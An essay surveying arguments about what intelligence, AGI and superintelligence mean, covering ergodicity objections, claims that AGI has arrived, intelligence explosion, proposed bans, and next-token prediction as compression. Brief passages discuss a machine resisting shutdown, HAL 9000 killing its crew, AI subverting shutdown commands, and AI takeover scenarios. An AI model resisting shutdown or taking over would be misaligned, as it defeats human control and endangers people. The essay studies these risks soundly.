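The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average for one individual over a long time equals the average across many individuals. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The players' average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the average across players is about 131 times the starting amount, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 0.5 per cent of it.

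Machine learning also assumes that later data will come from the same probability distribution as the test data. Otherwise, a low average error in testing does not guarantee a low average error later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic and have no fixed probability distribution, so good results in training and testing guarantee nothing about future performance.

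Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorems. In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, provided the layer is large enough and the inputs stay within a bounded region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can therefore imitate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training on finite data will find them. They add that the theorems apply to a fixed function on a fixed range of inputs, whereas new kinds of input keep appearing in life, and there may be no stable function to approximate. Their point about training is clearly right, so the theorems do not show that engineers can build a mind.

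Another defence relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate one. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require the equations and exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, a state nobody could measure. They also say that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. The last objection is weak, because real brains don't predict their environments reliably either. An exact simulation of Einstein, given suitable inputs, would presumably do physics as well as Einstein did.

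The argument from ergodicity has a similar gap. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so some non-ergodic processes can be modelled. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are much less regular. But they also define intelligence as responding adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and say that brains do this. Brains manage it without a complete model of their surroundings. A machine might do the same without being a model of a brain, just as chess programs beat Carlsen without modelling him. Chess has fixed rules and most of life doesn't, so Landgrebe and Smith may be right that machines will fail at open-ended tasks. But the lack of a guarantee that past experience will apply doesn't show that machines will fail, since people who move to a new country lack that guarantee too.

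Landgrebe and Smith do examine the evidence on performance, but it gives them less support than they need. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. It checked 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct programs and so made models look worse than they are. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which makes them look better than they are. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks don't show that the abilities are missing, and that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests that resist memorisation.

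They still predict that machines won't be able to handle token sequences that aren't in their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any paragraph a user types is a new sequence, and language models can handle those. The prediction is more plausible if it is about unfamiliar kinds of problem, and only tests on such problems can settle that.

### Having something at stake

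A different argument from biology concerns what an intelligent system cares about. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that things matter to an organism because it depends on its environment and can die. He calls organisms autopoietic, which means that they mainly produce themselves, by continually maintaining and repairing their own bodies. Natural selection has removed those that did this badly. A robot with a camera and legs would not be embodied in his sense unless its own existence depended on what it did.

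Bruiger concludes that the intelligence of an ordinary AI program belongs to its designers. The program's goals are theirs, and so is the information it processes, because only they can use that information for their own purposes. He likewise argues that a reward signal makes no difference to a machine unless the machine values something, as a rat values food because it needs to eat. Legg and Hutter's measure assumes an agent that pursues reward, which in Bruiger's view leaves out whatever would make it an agent.

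His argument explains goals better than it explains ability. A company's accountant may pursue only the company's goals, and even dislike them, but the skill is still the accountant's. A chess program's designers gave it the goal of winning, but they did not think of its moves and usually could not have found them, so by Block's test the moves do not merely repeat the designers' thinking. Bruiger's biological definition of intelligence as the ability to survive also does badly on Carnap's criterion of similarity, because it is far from ordinary use. He accepts that it makes every living thing intelligent, which would include bacteria.

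Bruiger recommends building powerful tools instead of an artificial general intelligence that can look after itself in any situation. People want such a system to still do what they tell it, but if only an organism-like agent can be that independent, it will have purposes of its own, which may conflict with those of its makers. He also says that superintelligence can be no more coherent than ordinary intelligence, and mocks both as supposed quantities of an imaginary substance, "smartonium". That objection applies to anyone who treats intelligence as a single substance that machines might have more of, but not to Bostrom's definition, which only compares performance.

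### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that machines already have general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their definition requires breadth (abilities in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

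Chen and colleagues judge machines as we judge one another. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people would reach the third.

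Critics have concentrated on Chen and colleagues' replies to objections. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models have no bodies by saying that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely by text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, points out that Hawking had a body all his life, which makes him a poor example. The alien is a better one. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notices that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human tasks but dismiss the demand for bodily skills as human-centred. They could avoid this inconsistency by saying that movement is not a cognitive task, but that would be a choice about how to define general intelligence.

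Models also rarely act until someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it always answered correctly, even though it spoke only when consulted. This shows that some kinds of intelligence don't need initiative, but general intelligence may still need it. People also decide which problems are worth working on, and Bruiger notes that this is a different skill from solving them.

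Language models also need far more training data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who reached it in one year. This reply works if intelligence is what a system can do now, but it doesn't answer someone who, like Chollet, equates intelligence with efficient learning.

Chen and colleagues' reply about world models is the most vulnerable. They say that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Block's machine would pass that test, because its programmers would have written sensible answers to "what if" questions. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the whole claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles. But a functionalist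 can deny that a look-up table like Block's has a mind, since its internal states don't have the right causal roles. Chen and colleagues could say the same if they treated answers to "what if" questions as evidence of a world model rather than as all that having one requires.

### Whether behaviour is good evidence

Chen and colleagues' argument then becomes an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Maudlin objects that such an inference should use all available evidence, including what we know about the system's origin. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes. Maudlin thinks a person's conversation is good evidence of intelligence partly because we know a human brain produced it, and that reason doesn't apply to a computer's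 conversation.

Maudlin is right that the origin of an answer matters, but origins don't always count against machines. A perfect exam paper is weak evidence of skill if the student had seen the answers, and much stronger evidence if the questions were new. Language models have read many published questions and answers, so their success on those may be an echo in Block's sense. Success on problems that nobody had solved before would be much harder to explain that way. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can fit inside the visible universe, but this assumes they are unintelligent, which is what the evidence was supposed to decide.

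Edward Feser, a philosopher in the scholastic tradition, rejects the inference in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He considers the definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as tasks that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad to distinguish intelligence from imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove that he has found gold rather than pyrite, even if he has. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another. He regards skill in mathematics or language as a consequence of that capacity, so he thinks Chen and colleagues beg the question when they define intelligence by such skills.

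Feser adds that we already know AI only simulates intelligence. Nobody wonders whether the stage magicians Penn and Teller have real magical powers, because we know they use ordinary tricks. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings, so a better program can produce only a more convincing imitation.

Feser's complaint about the definition is fair, but his analogy to sleight of hand begs the question in the other direction. We know that sleight of hand isn't magic because magic, by definition, would break the ordinary laws of nature. Feser's definition of intelligence doesn't rule out that an ordinary physical process could form concepts or reason. Neurons also respond to physical and chemical signals, not to meanings as such. If that fact rules out understanding in a computer, Feser needs to explain why it doesn't rule it out in a brain.

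The blog post *Turing cycles* criticizes the question more than the answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. It also objects to the shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people often use interchangeably with "superintelligence" and that evokes science-fiction robots. Its description of intelligence agrees with the case against a single scale. A model may meet Chen and colleagues' standard but fail the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives long-term memory a fifth of the total score, and there need not be any further fact about which verdict is correct.

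### Outperforming people without being intelligent

These disputes are easy to confuse with disputes about consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience. The man in Searle's room is conscious and still doesn't understand Chinese, so consciousness is not enough for understanding. Bruiger thinks a definition of intelligence need not mention consciousness, though he leaves open whether a machine could reach human-level intelligence without it. Deciding whether a machine is intelligent would not settle whether it can suffer, which is a question about consciousness.

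The views differ most over a machine that far outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task.

| What intelligence requires | Could a programmed computer perform that well? | If it did, would it be superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Only performance | Possibly | Yes |
| Performance that doesn't merely echo the designers | Possibly | Yes, if it worked out its own answers |
| Understanding, which no program provides by itself | Possibly | Not because of its program alone |
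| A self-maintaining body with needs of its own | Possibly, as a tool | Only if it were also such an agent |
| Abilities that depend on a complex system nobody can model | No | The case could not arise |

Only the last view implies that the machine will never exist. The other four differ on what to call the machine or whom to credit with its work. If it designed drugs, ran companies and found flaws in software better than any person or team, but understood nothing, a follower of Searle would deny that it was superintelligent. Its competitors would still go out of business, and a criminal could still use it to break into a bank and steal money.

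The reasons for these views can still affect what people should expect from machines. A machine that only repeated what its makers put into it would fail on problems they had not foreseen. A machine with needs of its own might resist being switched off, as an animal resists being killed, while a tool without such needs would have no stake in its own survival. Bruiger warns that superintelligent agents could threaten people whether or not anyone considers them conscious, and he leaves open whether tools without their own purposes could too.

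## Which claims about superintelligence need a definition of intelligence

Bruiger's warning concerns what machines might do, so it does not depend on how intelligence is defined. Other claims about superintelligence assume more about intelligence. Some rely only on a particular ability, such as skill at designing computer programs, while others compare all abilities or treat intelligence as a quantity that can double.

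### Whether it is possible

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees or elephants.

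The first two forms need very little theory. If a program could do whatever a human researcher does, engineers could aim for a speed superintelligence by running it on faster hardware, and for a collective one by running many coordinated copies. Legg points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. A computer may need many cycles to do what a brain does in one step, so the ratio of those numbers isn't a ratio of thinking speeds. But anyone can compare thinking speeds by timing a person and a machine on the same task.

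Some critics object that these two forms are only human-level thought with better equipment, just as a calculator does not count as more intelligent than its owner. They say a superintelligent machine would have to do something that people could not do even with unlimited time, and they doubt that this is possible. In their view, an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has long enough, and a result that nobody could ever explain to people would be noise.

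Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on this distinction, because it compares performance. If a machine finds a flaw in a bank's software in a minute and the bank's engineers would need a month, the fact that they would eventually find it doesn't make the bank any safer. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of arguments on the LessWrong forum, quotes a related objection from David Deutsch, that AI is nothing special because the world already has billions of people. It replies that speed, easy copying and coordinated goals would be transformative on their own. Billions of people have none of these advantages. They cannot copy a surgeon's skill overnight, for example, and they rarely agree on a goal.

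The unlimited-time test is also too strict. A person with enough paper could work through any computer program by hand, so no computer could ever pass. But that person might understand the result no better than the man in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. Being able to carry out every step of a process is different from being able to devise or understand it.

A better reply to the critics is that minds can differ in quality. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. More time or a patient teacher would not help the chimpanzees, so at least one difference between minds is more than a difference in speed.

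The gap between chimpanzees and us doesn't show that there is a similar gap above us. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold, perhaps with language, beyond which a mind can learn anything if someone explains it slowly enough, and there may be no second threshold. Quality superintelligence therefore needs a theory of intelligence more than the other forms do, because saying that a machine is to us as we are to chimpanzees requires some idea of what separates us from chimpanzees. But Bostrom's definition doesn't require quality superintelligence, because a machine could greatly outperform people through speed or numbers alone.

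### Whether it would be dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an intelligent machine could kill people even if nobody had defined intelligence. If machines covered the Earth with their own infrastructure and produced enough waste heat to boil the oceans, for example, people would die regardless of the definition. Similarly, a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand combustion, and people made fires long before anyone understood the chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore use "intelligence" as a label for something people have observed but don't yet understand well, which is whatever lets human brains produce particle accelerators and military campaigns. They apply the label to the ability to predict and steer the world, not to any particular process inside the system.

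This is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence must be harmless because it is ill-defined. It doesn't show that the danger is real, because a person in a forest fire can see the flames, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. To argue that the danger is real, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on further claims: that such machines would pursue goals, that nobody would have intended those goals, that the machines would achieve them better by taking resources people need to survive, and that they could build their own industrial base. People can debate each of these claims without agreeing on what intelligence is. For example, a machine that can design a lethal virus and has a goal the virus would serve is dangerous even if it is bad at poetry.

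The history of fire also shows that a label establishes little. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained real fires by a substance that does not exist, phlogiston, which flammable things supposedly contained and released when they burned. People had also long thought of the Sun as a fire, although it shines by nuclear fusion rather than combustion. Similarly, the achievements that people attribute to intelligence can be real even if no single property explains them all.

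So the fire argument gives no reason to think that a single quantity rises from chimpanzees to people and can keep rising. A forest fire is deadly because it spreads, even if it doesn't keep getting hotter. Likewise, machines that aren't far more intelligent than a person might do great harm because there are many of them or because people have put them in charge of too much.

The critics who prefer to speak of better equipment worry about this. They cite HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had conflicting orders and resolved the conflict by killing the crew. HAL needed control of the spacecraft's life support, but no insight beyond human reach. They think the usual picture of superintelligence encourages fatalism, because people can't plan against thoughts they can't conceive. By contrast, engineers can study familiar faults in existing systems, even if those faults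 would do far more damage at greater speed and scale. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show that future machines will have only familiar faults.

### Whether machines would improve themselves explosively

The first step of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only skill at designing machines. But an explosion also requires the improvements to continue, stay large, and extend to abilities other than design.

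In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the steps in more detail, from human-level AI to AI beyond the human level, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, no successor will be more than about 21 per cent above the first.

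Percentages of intelligence make sense only if intelligence has a scale with a true zero, as length does. A rise from 20 to 22 degrees Celsius looks like 10 per cent, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 68 to 71.6, or about 5 per cent. Percentage changes in Epoch AI's index have the same limitation, because its designers chose the two scores that anchor the scale.

Even the claim that progress is speeding up depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose each of five generations of machines is better than the last at every task, so nobody disputes their order. Here are three ways to score them.

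| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Progress appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale X | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | accelerating |
| Scale Y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | steady |
| Scale Z | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 | slowing |

All three scales rank the machines in the same order, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one scale over another. The choice also matters in practice, because the steady recent rise on Epoch AI's index becomes exponential if one measures the odds of success on a given benchmark instead.

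Bostrom's 2014 book also treats intelligence as a quantity, and gives an equation for its growth:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort put into the system, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The reviewer who found three conceptions of intelligence in the book objects that the argument switches between them. If intelligence means the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, it is a collection of skills that may be largely unrelated, and there may be no general way to improve them all. A machine that was superb at improving AI programs could then make its successors better at some of those skills without improving the rest. The equation applies only if intelligence is a single quantity, and the ability to do a list of tasks is not one.

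Chalmers had anticipated this worry and offered a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It starts with any capacity, G, where an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. Skill at AI research might be one. G could then grow explosively, whatever intelligence turns out to be. If another ability people care about, such as skill at medicine, rises with G, it would grow too. This replaces the question of what intelligence is with two empirical questions, whether any capacity amplifies itself this way and which other abilities rise with it. G still needs a measure, but it can be an ordinary one, such as the time a system takes to make a specified improvement to a program.

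The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the growth of intelligence would accelerate even if intelligence were a measurable quantity. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he separates the claim that AI systems will become able to raise their own general intelligence from the claim that it will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, which could be false even if the first is true. One reason for his doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites an estimate that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that many of Bostrom's examples describe how rapid improvement might happen without giving evidence that it will.

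In Bostrom's equation, the speed of growth depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence because the machines do the design work themselves. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and if it rises with the square of intelligence, each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. The chip example is evidence that recalcitrance rises, but chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept hiring researchers. AI companies could add researchers much faster by copying programs, although the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make more chips. The dispute is therefore about whether the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty, and a definition of intelligence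 cannot settle that.

In 2017, Chollet criticised the idea of a "brain in jar" that could become arbitrarily intelligent independently of its situation. He thinks intelligence is always part of a broader system. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes this criticism and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Chollet had also complained that the theory of an intelligence explosion is about individual agents. MIRI's reply is that it makes little practical difference whether a computing system contains one agent or a hundred, if from outside it appears to pursue goals coherently.

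The evidence gives some support to both sides. Human brains have probably changed little since the Stone Age, yet people can now do far more with them, which suggests that tools, schools and accumulated knowledge account for much of the difference. But the brain matters too, since chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes did not develop human intellectual abilities. If ability depends on both the brain and these outside resources, a machine that improved only its own program would gain less each time until its data, tools and laboratories caught up. A capable machine could also improve those, so Chollet's objection gives a reason to expect a slower process but doesn't prove that there will be no explosion.

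### Whether it has arrived

People judging the same machine can disagree about whether AGI exists because they define it differently. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, it suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser reports several researchers' reactions in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for *Scientific American*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with language models. He and Peter Norvig had said so in 2023, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who helped to establish AGI as a field, thinks today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent one would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason better.

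More tests of Astra would do little to reconcile Bach and Agüera y Arcas, because Bach objects to how much text and computing power such systems need, and Agüera y Arcas's criterion sets no limit on either. Ben Goertzel, a third researcher, who has used Astra, raises the equipment objection again. He says that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. If Astra could also do what experts in virtually every field do, and was sufficiently faster than they are, it would be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

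Agüera y Arcas adds that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. He thinks generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2030 is, on his view, predicting something that has already happened, while on Bach's the forecast can come true only if machines learn far more efficiently. A forecast that a machine will prove a particular theorem by 2030 doesn't have this ambiguity, but people can infer less from it about what else the machine could do.

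On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order stating that the capabilities of the latest systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence" (text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order directs federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". But it gives the new term the old one's existing legal definition, which would probably include an email program's spam filter. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the definition is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people.

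By that definition, superintelligence arrived decades ago, but the order is no evidence that it has arrived by Bostrom's definition. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that after the midterm elections in November, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. If companies had to use the term for all their AI products, investors could not tell from it whether a company was building a spam filter or a machine that could outthink its engineers.

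### What governments could enforce

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Its introduction describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. The statement itself is a single sentence, quoted in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, but it doesn't define the term. This matters little in a petition, since people can agree on the general aim without agreeing on exactly which systems to ban. But a developer needs to know when to stop training a model, and the introduction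 describes only what the finished system can do.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in a bill introduced on 3 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to most definitions of AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence. If Chen, Belkin and colleagues were right in *Nature* that machines already have human-level intelligence, the ban would cover chatbots that people use every day.

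By 23 September the sponsors were using a narrower definition. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A system that only matches people no longer meets this part of the definition. But the new wording leaves unclear whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert, and "most domains" still requires someone to count domains. It also omits Bostrom's "greatly", so a narrow lead would be enough. These gaps matter more in the bill than in a petition because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

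Both versions add a second test, which a system meets if it could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the government. This test needs no definition of intelligence, and it would cover a machine that was very good at a few dangerous things and poor at everything else. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can safely let a system try. Inspectors would have to infer the answer from narrower abilities that they can test. The bill names two of these, subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and would have a new federal agency supervise their removal.

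Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. This number is easier to measure than intelligence because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against hardware records. But it does not measure intelligence. A better training method might produce an equally capable model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and the pause would not cover it.

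The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the day of the executive order, avoids the problem in another way. The term appears in the title but not in the four commitments. As quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, they require companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee oversee it all. Checking whether a company has appointed an auditor doesn't require knowing how intelligent its models are.

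The accord is voluntary and, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes, specifies no penalties. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a company that breaks such a public promise could still face an action for unfair or deceptive practices, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company had materially misled its investors. In such a case, a court would have to decide whether the company had done what it said it would do, but not whether its model was superintelligent.

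## The case that prediction is enough

A base model is trained only to give a high probability to the next token, and people disagree about whether this could teach a machine to reason. The main argument that it could starts from the fact that some tokens are much harder to predict than others.

### Tokens that take reasoning to predict

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in March 2023. According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal who committed the crime, and the next word is the criminal's name. To predict that name with confidence, a reader has to solve the crime. Sutskever concluded that the better a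 network predicts the next word, the better it understands the text.

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) gives an example that leaves less room for lucky guesses. He hides one symbol in a proof from a geometry textbook. A mathematician can tell from the surrounding paragraph that the symbol must name a point, but not which point. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Williamson contrasts this with a missing word in the opening of a 1909 algebra book, which introduces a monkey called Genius. There the reader has so little context that prediction is guesswork. He thinks most people imagine something like the monkey example when they call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that merely repeat likely words.

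*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a third example. A student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. The transcript contains the answer but none of the steps that led to it. If the answer is new, a system that can predict it must be able to do the physics.

A program could not get far in such cases by remembering which words usually follow which. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, imitated English by repeatedly opening a book at random, reading until he found the last word he had written down, and adding the word that came after it. The result was nonsense that sounded right for a few words at a time. Using longer sequences of words doesn't solve the problem, because most of them have never occurred. When Williamson was writing, Google found no page containing "tickled an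 echidna". A good predictor therefore has to use regularities that also hold for sentences nobody has written yet.

Sutskever goes further and calls text "a projection of the world". He argues that to predict text well, a network has to represent the process that produced it, including people and their situations. He points out that networks trained only on text learned that red is more like orange than like blue. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training data didn't label reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

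In *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (New Savanna blog, 2024), Bill Benzon objects that Sutskever confuses the world with people's ideas about it. Text shows how people think and talk, so in Benzon's view a model of text can at best approximate human ideas. The distinction is real, since a good predictor of posts on a flat-earth forum has to predict false statements. But some text depends more on the world than on anyone's opinion. The sunrise times in an almanac follow from the Earth's motion, and a model that could predict them for a town it had never read about would need something equivalent to the astronomy.

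### What the loss rewards

The examples suggest that good prediction sometimes requires reasoning. The mathematics of the loss explains why training rewards it. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next in some context, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The model's expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. Training can't change it. The second part is the divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, which is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. This follows from the fact that the natural logarithm of a positive number z is never more than z − 1, and equals it only when z = 1. Applying this inequality to each ratio q(x)/p(x) shows that the divergence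 cannot be negative, because the p's and the q's each add up to 1.

In the earlier jury example, the entropy is about 0.72 bits, and the divergence of the model that put 99 per cent on "guilty" adds 0.62 bits.

If the detective novel has ten characters, a predictor that has not followed the plot gives each a probability of 0.1, and its loss on the culprit's name is 3.32 bits. A predictor that has worked out the culprit and gives that name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits. Imitating the writer's style cannot make up the difference, because only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss. A perfect predictor would therefore have to do whatever reasoning the text requires, or something that gives the same results.

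The argument applies only to new text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes the training objective as matching the distribution of the data the model gets. A program that memorised its training text could match those data almost perfectly and still be unable to identify the culprit in a new crime novel. The "true probabilities" must therefore be those of the process that produces text, including text nobody has written yet.

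### Compression and the ideal predictor

Another way to see why prediction might require understanding is to treat it as compression, which means storing the same data in fewer bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, arithmetic coding. The sender and the receiver each have the same language model. The sender divides the numbers between 0 and 1 into intervals, one for each possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. The sender then takes the interval of the actual token, divides it in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. A single binary fraction inside the last interval identifies the whole text, because the receiver can run the model, repeat the divisions and see which intervals contain the fraction.

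A narrower interval takes more binary digits to locate. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.15 bits to the message, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 3.32 bits. These numbers equal the model's losses on those tokens, so the length of the compressed file is within a bit or two of the model's total loss on the text. Training a model to predict therefore also trains it to compress.

Compression makes the link between prediction and understanding more intuitive. The shortest way to store a long table of planetary positions is to write down the laws of motion and where the planets started. Sutskever said that compressing data really well requires extracting "all the hidden secrets" in it.

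Delétang and colleagues tested how far this ability extends beyond text. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte of grey image fragments and a gigabyte of recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. It reduced the images to 48.0 per cent of their size and the speech to 21.0 per cent. (These figures are from the results table; the abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 per cent.) PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent. Since nobody retrained the model, it must have picked up the patterns from the earlier part of each piece. Smaller networks trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images.

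This was striking evidence in 2023 that learning from text can produce a predictor that is useful elsewhere. But someone can compress a small grey fragment of a picture by noticing that neighbouring pixels are usually about equally bright, without any idea of what the picture shows. The figures also leave out the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes. If the receiver doesn't already have a copy, the sender has to include it, and a "compressed" gigabyte grows to about 14,000 per cent of its original size. Counting the model penalises memorisation, because a model that contained a copy of the data would save nothing. With its own size counted, a large model saves space only on datasets of terabytes or more.

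*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares many language models and reports that their average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as they compress text better. This could happen because better prediction brings better reasoning, or because developers with more money improve both at once. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) notes that later studies found the same link in other models, but warns against assuming it holds for programming, because code follows strict rules that ordinary language lacks.

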